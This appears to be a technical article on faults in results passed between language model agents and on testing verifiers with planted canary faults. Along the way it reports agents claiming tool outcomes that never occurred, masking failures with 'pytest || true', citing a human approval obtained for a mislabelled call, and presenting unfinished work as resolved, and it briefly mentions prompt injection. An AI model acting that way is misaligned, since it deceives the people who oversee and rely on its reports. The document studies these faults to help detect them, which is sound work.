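# Faults in results passed between language model agents, and how to test the verifiers that should catch them

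## What can go wrong when one agent passes a result to another

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads their output and decides what to do next. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job. For example, one agent may plan a piece of software and leave the coding to another, or answer customers' complaints and turn to a second agent whenever a refund is due. Agents pass each other both instructions and results. A *result* is anything one agent passes to another as established, such as a value, the output of a tool, a test report or a statement that a person has approved something. A *handoff* is the passing of a result from one agent to the next, whether in a direct message or through a summary, a shared memory or a queue. The *receiver* is the agent or program that acts on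 the result.

Receivers rarely repeat the work, since that would defeat the purpose of dividing it, so something has to decide whether a result is good enough to act on. The *verifier* is whatever makes that decision. It can be a *deterministic check*, which is a fixed program rule that might compare two identifiers, or a *model verifier*, which is a language model that reads the evidence and gives a judgement. Sometimes the verifier is only the receiver, which accepts the sender's result without checking it.

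A sender's word is weak evidence when the sender is a language model agent. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own proof, gives three reasons. Text from outside steers an agent, so instructions planted in a web page or an email can make it act against the people it works for, an attack called prompt injection. Models also report tool outcomes that never occurred, even without an attacker. Finally, a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

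Two open protocols standardise how such messages travel. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started, specifies how agents describe themselves and exchange tasks, messages and finished work. It reached its first stable version in March 2026, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a model calls a tool and how the tool's output comes back. As Ghosh points out, neither protocol gives the receiver a way to check a statement about what the sender did without relying on the sender, so the receiver must decide whether to believe it.

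### The test report

Suppose agent A writes and tests a program, and agent B decides whether to release it. A sends B one sentence, "all 212 tests passed", and B releases the program because of it. The release can be a mistake for four reasons, and A's message would be the same in each case.

The number may have changed on the way. The test runner, the program that executes the tests, may have counted 209 passes and 3 failures, which A, or some step that condensed A's log, then turned into 212 passes. This is *alteration*, a change in a result's content or stated status between producer and receiver. It can be unintentional.

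*Misattribution* occurs when a message credits a result to a producer, source or tool call that did not produce it. For example, a third agent, C, tests its own copy of the program, and its genuine report ends up in A's message as though it described A's code. An invented report is also misattributed. If A never ran the tests, it has credited the report to a run that does not exist.

*Out-of-scope reuse* happens when B uses A's result for something it does not cover, even if everything A reported is true. For example, A runs 212 tests and they all pass, but they cover only the payments module, and B relies on them to release the whole program.

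A result can also be valid when it is produced but out of date by the time another agent accepts it, a fault called *staleness*. Suppose A runs the full test suite at ten o'clock and reports the outcome accurately. A colleague merges new code at half past ten. At eleven, B reads the report and releases the program with the new code, which nobody has tested.

Alteration can look like out-of-scope reuse. Suppose the runner's report ended with the words "payments module only", and a summary made on the way to B left them out. B then uses the tests for more than they cover, but the fault is alteration because the content changed between producer and receiver. The same is true if the summary drops "unverified" or "preliminary". Comparing the delivered text with the original reveals the omission, whereas in plain out-of-scope reuse the two texts match word for word.

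Every stale report could also be called out of scope, since it covers version 41 and B is releasing version 42. The difference is that a stale result was once in scope. At ten o'clock A's report covered the program that B meant to release, and a later event changed that, whereas the payments tests never covered the whole program. A verifier can check scope by comparing two descriptions, but to check for staleness it has to look up the program's current state, and do so again if B waits.

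Misattribution overlaps with alteration when somebody edits the producer's name in a report. One case can also have two faults at once, as C's report may describe another program as well as another run. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026), a study of how to diagnose faults in groups of agents, gives a purer example of misattribution. Two independent sources, with a weight of two each, support the right verdict. Two reports with a weight of three each support the wrong one, but both are unaltered copies of a single wire story. If the system mistakenly credits the story to two sources and counts both copies, the wrong verdict wins six to four. If it counts the story once, the right verdict wins four to three.

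For B's decision the label makes little difference, because any one of these faults is reason enough not to release. It matters more to whoever has to repair the system, or to build *canaries*, test cases with a known and deliberate fault. (Published taxonomies drawn from recorded runs cut the field along other lines.)

### Four conditions for accepting a result

Turned round, the faults become conditions. Write *r* for the result, *u* for the use that B wants to make of it, and *t* for the moment at which B acts. B should accept the result only if

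Integrity(*r*) ∧ Attribution(*r*) ∧ Scope(*r*, *u*) ∧ Freshness(*r*, *t*)

where ∧ means "and". The conditions do not trade off against each other: an impeccable signature does nothing about the code that arrived at half past ten. The letters in brackets matter too. Integrity and attribution concern the result and its origin. Scope also depends on *u*, which A may not know, and freshness depends on *t*, which still lies in the future when A writes the report. However careful A is, it cannot settle those two in advance on B's behalf.

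Security writers sometimes use "integrity" to cover all of this. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) applies the word to information that is accurate, unaltered and consistent across systems and over time. It adds "contextual integrity", which requires people and programs to use even accurate data within its proper bounds. In the formula, integrity means only that the content has not changed.

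To check any of the conditions, the verifier needs something besides the sentence "all 212 tests passed".

| Condition | Fault it excludes | What it means for B | What the verifier must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Alteration | The report reads as the test runner wrote it | A hash of the original report, or a signature over it |
| Attribution | Misattribution | The report comes from A's run for this task | The identifiers of the producer and of the call, with a nonce against replays |
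| Scope | Out-of-scope reuse | The tests cover everything that B will release | A statement of what the runner tested |
| Freshness | Staleness | Nobody has changed the program since the run | The version number at the run and the current one |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data; in practice, any change to the data changes the fingerprint. A *signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A *nonce* is a value used in only one message, so that a receiver can recognise a second copy of a message it has already acted on. A *version counter* is a number that goes up with every change to an object, so that two readings show whether the object changed between them.

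All of these create a *binding*, a checkable link between a result and the call, task, object or state it belongs to. A binding gives little assurance if the agent being checked supplies it. When the hash travels in the same message as the report, whoever changes the report can compute a new hash to match. A2A's first stable version introduced signed Agent Cards, which, as the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* explains, verify an agent's identity. That helps B establish that the message came from A, but not whether the tests passed, since A can sign a mistaken report. Ghosh therefore gives the keys to a separate service that the agent cannot control. The service records the agent's tool calls, and a claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven.

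The names an agent gives its own calls can also be misleading. Ghosh describes an agent that names a call "refund-81-approved", has a person approve it, and then cites the approval as permission for a refund, although the call was a request to read a file. A verifier would catch this if it traced the approval back to the call and checked what the call did, but not if it only matched names.

Ordinary protocol fields can guard against some of these faults. In MCP, the maker of a tool can publish an output schema, a formal description of the shape its output should have, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises the receiving program to check results against it. This check catches a report in which the number of passes is missing or is a word instead of a number, but not one that gives 212 passes instead of 209. The caching rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) do include a scope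 condition: a program must not reuse a stored response for a request whose method or parameters differ from those of the original request.

A time-to-live specifies how long the recipient may consider a response fresh. Model Context Protocol's proposal *TTL for list results* describes it as an estimate, not a guarantee, because the server may change the underlying data before that period ends. It applies to lists of tools and to resources such as files. The Model Context Protocol release announcement (2026) does not list tool call output, where a test report would come from, among the responses that carry a time-to-live. Tool output can include an optional modification time, but that helps B only if B also knows when the program last changed.

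Freshness seems to be the hardest condition to meet with records alone. Ghosh tested the proposed protocol on a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of them false, and it accepted 10 of the false ones. In all 10, the sender cited a passing run of a test suite, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the low total calls for some caution. It is more believable that the errors were all of this kind, because a log entry showing that something happened can't show whether it still holds.

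A result can meet all four conditions and still be useless. The conditions exclude faults that arise between producer and receiver, but not poor work by the producer. Another of Ghosh's examples is the command `pytest || true`, which runs a test suite and then signals success whether or not the tests passed. B could receive an intact, correctly attributed and fresh report that this command succeeded and still not know whether the tests passed.

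### The argument from identical inputs

Even a highly capable verifier needs the items in the table.

A verifier that receives only A's sentence cannot tell whether the program has changed since A's run. Suppose A's run is at ten o'clock. On one morning, nothing happens to the program between the run and B's action. On another, a colleague merges new code at half past ten, before B acts. The verifier receives the same sentence on both mornings, so if it is deterministic, it makes the same decision. A verifier that tosses a coin, or a language model that samples its answers, rejects with some probability *p*. Since *p* depends only on the evidence, it is also the same on both mornings. If the verifier rejects 30% of the stale reports, it also rejects 30% of the good ones.

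This argument applies to any verifier, from a three-line script to the most capable language model. It also extends to evidence that differs slightly between sound and faulty cases. The share of faulty cases that a verifier rejects, minus the share of sound cases that it rejects, can never exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence in the two kinds of case. This distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common.

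Clever verifiers do catch faults, which is a good reason to want one. A clever verifier might remember that the program has 240 tests and wonder about the other 28, or open the repository's log before deciding. But the memory and the log are new evidence, and once the verifier has them, its inputs on the two mornings can differ. Intelligence helps a verifier know what to ask for, but if the sentence leaves out a fact, even a clever verifier can't get it from the sentence alone.

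How much information a calling agent can ask for depends on the system it runs in. A2A treats the called agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets the agent's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or internal plan.

Han turns the same idea into a method of diagnosis, which considers every complete course of events that could have produced exactly the records a run left behind. If all of them break a given rule, the records support the verdict that the run broke it. If none of them does, the records rule it out. If some do and others don't, the verdict is "unknown", which Han treats as a correct answer. Removing records can only add to the possible courses of events, so a settled verdict may become unknown but can never change to its opposite. A missing record does not prove that an event didn't happen.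 For example, if nobody logged what B received, the log cannot show that B never received a warning. A receipt counts only when it is bound to the caller, the content and the operation it reports on.

In the same paper, Han replayed runs of small agent teams up to the step where a rule applies, then let them continue, once unchanged, once with the rule broken and once with the rule restored. In 43 of 72 runs with a broken rule for admitting evidence, the team still reached the right answer, so a verifier that checked only the answer would have missed the broken rule. Without worked examples, a language model identified 26% of the broken rules from the public outputs and 63% from internal records.

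Better records more than doubled the score, but over a third of the faults still went undetected. The argument from identical inputs establishes only the most a verifier can do, and a given verifier may fall short of that. With the same records, a model given a generic prompt often claimed certainty that the records did not support, and prompts that spelled out what counts as evidence largely fixed this. The fix may not work as well on other workflows. When Han removed irrelevant records, which should change nothing, the model kept its verdict in all 287 valid pairs of cases from the benchmark but in only 13 of 28 pairs from a workflow that other people had built. The tasks also differed, so the second figure is a reason for caution but not a good measure of how well the prompts transfer.

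### Evidence that may or may not apply

A verifier often cannot tell whether one of the conditions holds. For example, A's report names version 41, the program is now at version 42, and nobody has written down what changed. Cho and Gupta (2026) argue in *SCAFFOLD* that the report should then not count as support at all, even though most changes are small.

Cho and Gupta study skills, the scripts and procedures that an agent stores after a success and uses again later. They say that their framework does not resolve delegation among several agents, but the problem has the same form, because in both cases somebody wants to rely on evidence gathered in a different context. For each piece of evidence and each claim, they assign one of three values. The value 1 means that the evidence applies in the new context, 0 means that it does not, and "?" means that there is too little information to tell.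 Only evidence with the value 1 can support a decision.

To decide whether earlier evidence supports a new claim, one lists the premises that connect the two and marks whether each still holds as true, false or unknown. The evidence carries over only if every premise is true. In the paper's example, a refund procedure was tested on refunds of up to $100, in one region, under a policy that did not require a supervisor's approval. A new request is for $150 in another region, where the policy does require approval. The earlier check that the request has the right technical format still applies if the payment interface has not changed. The tests on amounts up to $100 do not apply to $150. It is unknown whether an earlier refund that settled correctly tells us anything about the new region, so that refund cannot yet be used as evidence.

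The verifier should give no credit to evidence marked "?", because the known facts don't settle whether that evidence applies. The unrecorded change to version 42 could be a corrected spelling mistake or a rewrite of the payments code, and a verifier that counts the old report as support would count it in both cases. If unknown applicability earned partial credit, a sender with an outdated report would also do better to leave out the version number than to state it.

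An unknown status need not lead to refusal. In Cho and Gupta's scheme, an active prohibition leads to denial, complete support with no unacceptable uncertainty leads to permission, and everything else goes to a further test or a review. Ghosh is more lenient and lets a message through with a mark that some claim in it is unproven, which the receiver should treat only as testimony. The stricter rule looks safer for a release that B cannot take back, but it may take more work than it saves when B can undo the step in a minute.

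The rule also deliberately treats failed tests differently from passed ones. A test that failed in the old context may not apply in the new one, but Cho and Gupta do not allow anyone to discard it for that reason, because a sender could then hide a failure by declaring it irrelevant. They keep the failed test and examine it separately as a possible *defeater*, a finding that could cancel the support from other evidence.

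Checking the premises one by one can take less work than rejecting every old report. In a constructed example, an invoice-checking procedure has passed 12 checks when a new version of its tax software changes how the software rounds. Only 3 checks depend on rounding, so the other 9 remain usable for their own narrow claims. If repeating each check takes *k* units of work, and finding which ones the change affects takes *h*, the saving is 9*k* − *h*, which is positive only when *h* is less than 9*k*. The same calculation applies to B's 212 tests, and if they run in seconds, rerunning them all will usually take less work.

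All of this depends on a complete list of premises. Cho and Gupta, who ran no experiments, themselves describe a case where the list is incomplete. A backup test confirms that a file exists and that its checksum, a kind of hash, is right, but nobody has listed the premise that the file can be restored. An upgrade then breaks restoration. Both listed premises still hold, so under the rule the old test still counts as evidence for a backup that no longer works.

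## How to test a verifier with canaries

Planting faults on purpose is a direct way to find out what a verifier misses. The tester takes a sound result, makes one change that should make it unacceptable, and submits both versions. The changed version is the canary, and the sound version is its *matched control*. A good verifier rejects the canary and accepts the control.

Such cases have several names. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) calls them "planted defects", *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) calls them "seeded defects", and papers closer to software testing call them mutants, injected faults or negative cases. "Canary" also has other meanings in security. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), canaries are properties inserted into a conversation so that an investigator can trace an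 agent to its owner. *Springdrift* (2026) places random tokens in a model's context and rejects an input if the tokens appear in the output. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) adds questions such as "What is 2+2?" to prompts to detect a model whose hidden behaviour has been activated.

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) comes closest to using "canary" for results passed between agents. Agents on Roy's platform produce signals about cryptocurrency markets, and a quality gate filters them. Roy mixes deliberately bad signals, called canaries, with the real ones. Several canaries match the faults defined above. Historical data presented as current is stale, and a real event credited to the wrong protocol is misattributed.

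### Making the cases

A test case includes the message, whatever the verifier may consult, and how the receiver wants to use the result. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take a case that the verifier ought to accept.
2. Choose one kind of fault and make one change that produces it.
3. Keep the unchanged case as the matched control.
4. Confirm, without the verifier under test, that the change makes the result unacceptable.
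5. Remove labels, file names and comments that give the answer away, and shuffle the canaries and controls.
6. Submit each case in a fresh session. Record whether the verifier accepts, rejects or gives no verdict, with its stated reason and its version.
7. Count each kind of fault separately.

In the control for the earlier test report example, the runner's log shows 212 passes on version 41, the current version. A reports that number, and B is about to release the program. Each canary differs from the control in one respect.

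| Fault | What differs in the canary | How to confirm that B should not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The log shows 209 passes and 3 failures, but the report still gives 212 passes | Compare the report with the log |
| Misattribution | The 212 passes come from agent C's run on its own copy, but the report credits them to A's run | Trace the report to the run that produced it |
| Out-of-scope reuse | B is also about to release a second program, which the tests do not cover | List what the tests cover |
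| Staleness | A colleague has merged code that breaks two of the tests | Run the tests again on the current version |

In the stale canary, A's report is word for word the same as in the control. A verifier that receives only the report has the same input in both cases, so a miss points to missing evidence.

Some faults can be planted only in certain results. *CatchBench* (2026) plants faults in 188 recorded runs of coding agents, 82 of them cases of stale state. It could plant a stale fault in a run only if the agent had read the same file earlier, because otherwise there was no older reading to point back to.

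People tend to skip the confirmation because the change looks harmful to whoever made it. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the output of data-analysis tools and used scripts to check whether the alteration changed the conclusion. With fixed tool calls, it clearly did in 119 of 131 tasks. A tester who counted the other 12 as canaries would blame the verifier for accepting results that may have been good enough.

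A canary also has to reach the system it is meant to test. When Tao and Yin let agents choose their own tools, only 74% to 86% of runs encountered an altered output, depending on the software around the model. One comparison in the clinical manuscript study has a similar problem. It tested a set of fixed program rules and a language model reviewer on the same 27 defects, but the reviewer read only the prose, and some of the defects were in analysis code or the bibliography file.

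A verifier can reject a canary for a reason unrelated to the planted defect, so it is worth recording the reason it gives. In the astrophysics study, a language model checked whether the reason for each rejection named the planted defect. The study also planted some errors in two versions, one where the accompanying test fails because of the error and one where it passes anyway. Comparing the results for the two versions shows whether a reviewer finds errors itself or only reads test results.

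### Testing the test cases

The method comes from *mutation testing*, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978 as a way to judge a program's tests. A tester makes a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one small error, and runs the tests on it. If they all still pass, they cannot detect that error. Testing with canaries works the same way, with the result in place of the program and the verifier in place of the tests.

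Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, use both ideas to examine verifiers that language models write. For each of 222 tasks, a model had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The researchers then ran it on hidden cases, 4,993 in all, of which 1,566 were valid and 3,427 invalid. The benchmarks from which the tasks came already had verifiers, and these supplied the reference verdicts. Because a bad case or a bad reference verdict would look like a mistake by the model, Yin and colleagues first screened both:

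- The reference verifier must give each case the verdict that its maker intended.
- It must repeat that verdict when somebody reruns it from the same starting state.
- A record must link every verdict to the exact case and the exact version of the verifier.
- Two cases of one task must not have opposite labels if they give the verifier identical information.
- The cases must expose three trivial verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
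- If somebody disables or changes one check in the reference verifier, at least one case must get a different verdict.

The last requirement is mutation testing, which modifies the verifier to test the set of cases. If a tester deletes the version comparison from a verifier and every canary still gets the same verdict, the set contains no working test of staleness. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such modifications, and their cases exposed every one.

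The rule about identical information suits a benchmark, where a pair that no verifier could get right only adds noise. Someone testing a verifier already in use may want to keep such pairs, because they show which evidence the verifier does not receive.

Screening removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. In 35 of these, the program that read the test output had counted skipped tests as passes, so the reference verdicts were wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) screens its cases in much the same way, and a person settles every case in which the official verdict contradicts the intended label. It creates nearly correct canaries through simple edits, such as removing the last database change from a correct run or one of the added lines from a correct software patch.

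### Two rates

The *detection rate* is the share of canaries that the verifier rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of matched controls that it rejects:

*d* = rejected canaries / all canaries

*f* = rejected controls / all controls

Neither the detection rate nor the false rejection rate is worth much alone. A verifier that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, and language models do write such verifiers. Yin and colleagues compared verifiers written by 19 models. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In the records of nine models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case of their task. On tasks that depend on the final state of a system, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers let no attack through but accepted only 23.0% of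 the valid solutions.

One of these programs was meant to check whether an agent had handled a credit card application correctly. Its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model that wrote the program had tried to test it on a valid solution of its own, but the test failed because the budget for running tests had run out, and the model submitted the program anyway. In other cases the model's own tests passed, but only because they shared the program's mistaken assumption. A single control would not have revealed that mistake, so it helps to have several controls that reach a valid result by different routes.

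Zhang and colleagues likewise found that generated verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The verifier in *AgentSynth* (2025), which judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, did well on both detection and false rejection. It accepted 12% of near misses and 94% of harmless variants, which gives a detection rate of 88% and a false rejection rate of 6%.

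The difference *d* − *f* is a better single figure than either rate. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and the total variation distance limits it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much this difference can depart from the detection rate alone. The testbed is a simulated customer-support desk with 100 clean runs and 300 runs that contain one injected fault. In four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, the agent's final reply to the customer is identical to the reply without the fault. A model verifier that saw only the customer's request and the reply still had detection rates of 34% to 76% on these four.

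The verifier rejected the clean versions just as often, so *d* − *f* was zero for each of the four kinds of fault and it had detected nothing. The rates varied because it rejected runs more often in some situations than in others. It rejected 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, for example, so any fault that can only occur in a refund appeared easy to catch. When Mohammadi reran the prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, but *d* − *f* was still zero. When the same model was told to check every step and was shown all of them, it caught every fault of these four kinds and rejected none of the 100 clean runs.

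The astrophysics study had 65 planted defects and 69 controls without defects, and its checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The three GPT models tested as reviewers caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, so they may have caught more defects partly because they were more likely to reject any result.

### What forty canaries can establish

Suppose that a tester makes 40 canaries, ten for each fault, and the verifier catches 30. The figures below are invented.

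| Fault | Caught | Detection rate | What the result allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | 10 of 10 | 100% | at least 74% |
| Misattribution | 10 of 10 | 100% | at least 74% |
| Out-of-scope reuse | 10 of 10 | 100% | at least 74% |
| Staleness | 0 of 10 | 0% | at most 26% |
| All | 30 of 40 | 75% | |

This verifier misses every stale result, which its overall detection rate of 75% doesn't show. That rate also depends on the mix of faults in the test, which the tester chose. If 70% of the faults that occur in practice are stale results and the other three kinds make up 10% each, the same verifier catches 30% of them.

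The catch rate of zero is uncertain too. If the verifier catches a share *p* of stale results, it misses ten in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This probability is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, which is the upper limit on the catch rate at 95% confidence. A verifier that catches a quarter of all stale results would still catch none of the ten about once in eighteen tests. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the tester would need 59 stale canaries and no catches. Reading the code may be quicker, because if the verifier never looks up the current version, it will miss stale results.

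It is tempting to get a larger sample by submitting the same ten canaries ten times each. But a deterministic check gives the same verdict every time, so after a hundred submissions the tester still knows about ten cases. A model verifier varies somewhat, but a case that misleads it once will often mislead it again. If the verdicts on one case have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* verdicts on each of *n* cases are worth about

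*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent verdicts. With ten cases, ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 18 instead of 100. Repeats do tell the tester how consistent the verifier is, which is a separate question.

Canaries can also be near-repeats of each other. One of Mohammadi's faults adds an invented promise to the reply, and its 50 cases use only four sentences. The verifier that checked every step caught one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 of its cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42. Its 18% detection rate therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence appeared. A majority vote over three verdicts did not help. It missed 42 of the 50 cases, and in 32 of those none of the three verdicts was a rejection.

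### How many rejections are real

A test suite is usually full of faults, since that is what it is for. In service most results are sound, and then even a low false rejection rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of results are faulty and that the verifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 results, 100 are faulty, and the verifier rejects 90 of these. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. Of 585 rejections, 90 are real faults, or about 15%. In general, if *π* is the share of faulty results, the share of rejections that are real is

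*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The verifier is still useful, because only about one in a thousand of the results it accepts is faulty, down from one in a hundred. Whether that is worth 495 false alarms depends on what happens after a rejection. If B reruns the tests, each false alarm wastes only a minute. If a person has to investigate each rejection, they will find nothing wrong in about five cases out of six and may stop looking carefully. The false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the rejections to be correct.

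Small sets of controls cannot establish rates that low. If the verifier rejects 2 of 40 controls, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 15%, and then only about 6% of rejections would be correct. Mohammadi makes the same calculation for the verifier with no false rejections in 100 clean runs. Its true rate could be as high as 3.6%, using a slightly stricter two-sided limit. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its rejections could be correct.

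### The comparison with a second attempt

Canaries can also show whether telling an agent to verify its evidence helps. Comparing agents with and without the instruction isn't enough to show this, because an agent that verifies usually also gets another attempt at the task, and that alone may explain why it does better.

Tao and Yin separated the two. Their agents answered questions about small tables, and a program altered what a tool returned but left the table correct. For example, it attached the highest revenue to the wrong store. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 118 tasks under four arrangements.

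| Arrangement | What the second run receives | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | There is no second run | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Double-pass | The same task, without the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification-only | The first answer as an untrusted claim, with an instruction to check it against the source | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Generic Guard | The first answer and that instruction, with a checklist for both runs | 97% | 40 seconds |

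Generic Guard gained eight percentage points over Base, but a plain second attempt gained eleven. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from zero to 5.4 points in favour of the plain attempt, so the result is too uncertain to conclude that the checklist does harm. The low score for Verification-only is also doubtful, because two people who scored 20 of the tasks by hand judged all 20 of its answers correct, while the automatic scorer had passed only 16. The experiment does not show that the verification prompts work better than simply trying again.

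This probably happened because the program altered only the first suitable output, so any later tool call could return the correct figures, whether or not the agent was trying to verify anything. In a smaller experiment on three public tables, the researchers directly controlled the evidence in the second run. With clean evidence, all 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When every relevant output remained corrupt, no retry or review did.

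Tao and Yin also ran tests in which later outputs could be corrupt too. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check after the first alteration had returned corrupt evidence. How often an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of how well it catches faults. For B, the fair comparison is between a verifier that examines A's report at length and one that ignores the report and reruns the tests.

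### Artificial faults and real ones

Researchers have long asked whether the mutants used in mutation testing resemble the mistakes programmers make. René Just and colleagues posed the question in the title of a 2014 paper, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* The same question applies to canaries. *CatchBench* plants its faults because labelled real ones do not exist in large numbers, and its own assessment lists the realism of its newer set of faults as undetermined.

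Mohammadi directly compares how well a verifier catches injected faults and natural ones. Besides injecting faults into scripted runs, the study let a language model work the support desk for 60 episodes and used fixed rules to find its errors. The rules flagged 13 episodes, and in all 13 the model had stopped too early. The step-checking verifier had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops, but it caught only 6 of these 13. In the 7 it missed, the model looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read as though it had resolved the matter, a pattern the injector never produced. Thirteen episodes is a small sample, and the same model both did the work and judged it, but the drop from 88% to 46% is a good reason not to quote a canary score as the detection rate in service.

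Artificial faults can also be too easy to catch, for reasons that are hard to notice. In 75 of the injected faults, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still named the right one, because the injector had changed the refund but not the reply. In all 20 refund replies that the model wrote itself, it named the amount it had refunded. A verifier that reads every step therefore had an extra clue in the artificial cases, the mismatch between the refund and the reply. If an operator has kept records of past incidents, canaries copied from them would avoid some of this problem.

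### Canaries in live systems

An operator can also mix canaries with real results while the system is running, which tests the verifier with its actual settings and workload. The danger is that if the verifier misses a canary, another agent may act on the false result. For example, if the verifier accepts a false test report, B releases the program.

The canary therefore needs a second barrier after the verdict. The program that carries out releases can keep a list of canary identifiers and, when it receives a listed item, record the decision without releasing the item. The verifier must not see the list. The operator also has to delete canaries from any shared memory or summary they reached, because another agent may later mistake one for a fact. CodeWall's *validate with canaries*, a guide to testing a security scanner with deliberate flaws, advises against using them in production. It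 recommends using a staging environment (a copy of the system that serves no real users), removing the flaws afterwards, and telling colleagues that they are intentional.

HOL's *Canary Commons* is a collection of 100 cases that test whether agents obey instructions hidden in untrusted text. The cases are harmless in themselves because they contain no real credentials and any address in them ends in "example.invalid", which can never lead anywhere. The same precaution would work for false results, but no genuine result contains such an address, so a verifier could learn to reject the address and score perfectly.

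Something like this may have happened on Roy's platform, with no intent to cheat. One group of canaries consisted mainly of claims that were true but out of date or too minor to report. The gate caught 33% of them for more than 70 rounds, and a panel of three language models brought no lasting improvement. Roy then wrote fixed rules for the known patterns, with names such as STALE_NARRATIVES, and the rate rose to 100% and stayed there for over 40 rounds. Roy concludes that fixed rules beat a model's judgement where safety is critical, but the figures show only that rules written for known patterns keep catching those patterns. The group has just five canaries, and repeating them for 40 rounds provides weaker evidence than 200 independent tests would.

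Testing whether the gate can now recognise staleness in general would require out-of-date claims that whoever wrote the rules had never seen. Operators can hold back some of their canaries for this purpose and replace them once anyone has used them to improve the verifier. They can also make harmless edits to the controls, so that signs of editing do not distinguish the canaries. Finally, they can run the verifier without the evidence that reveals the fault, for instance by withholding the current version number from a test of staleness. If it still rejects more canaries than controls, by more than chance would explain, it is detecting some other difference between them.

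## Faults seen in recorded runs and released software

Canaries measure how well a verifier catches planted faults. To learn which faults arise on their own, researchers read *traces*, which are records of agents' messages and tool calls, and bug reports on the software that carries results between agents.

### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) investigates why teams of agents often did little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. An early version of the study covered more than 200 tasks in seven frameworks, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play the roles of a software company. By October the dataset had grown to 1,642 traces. People read 150 traces to identify the kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the full set. The taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups.

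| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
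| Task verification | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers often made only superficial checks, so having one did not guarantee a correct result. For instance, confirming that a program compiles gives little evidence that it does what the user asked.

The modes describe what a team did wrong, so they don't correspond one to one with the four faults defined earlier. If agent B releases a program based on a stale test report, an annotator would record "no or incomplete verification" if B never checked the report and "incorrect verification" if B checked and approved it, but neither label shows that the report was out of date.

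The 2025 traces come from models that developers have since replaced, but verification is still a weak point in newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs with three later models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. No other failure mode differed as much between failed and successful runs. Repeated steps were common in both, appearing in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. Labelling may explain part of the gap for verification, since a wrong final answer is itself a reason to label the check before it incorrect.

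### Agents that work for different people

In the systems behind MAST, the agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have neither. Each agent acts for its own *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions and interests it holds privately. It runs in a sealed container with its own documents and tools, and can reach the other agents only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, from legal work to auctions, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

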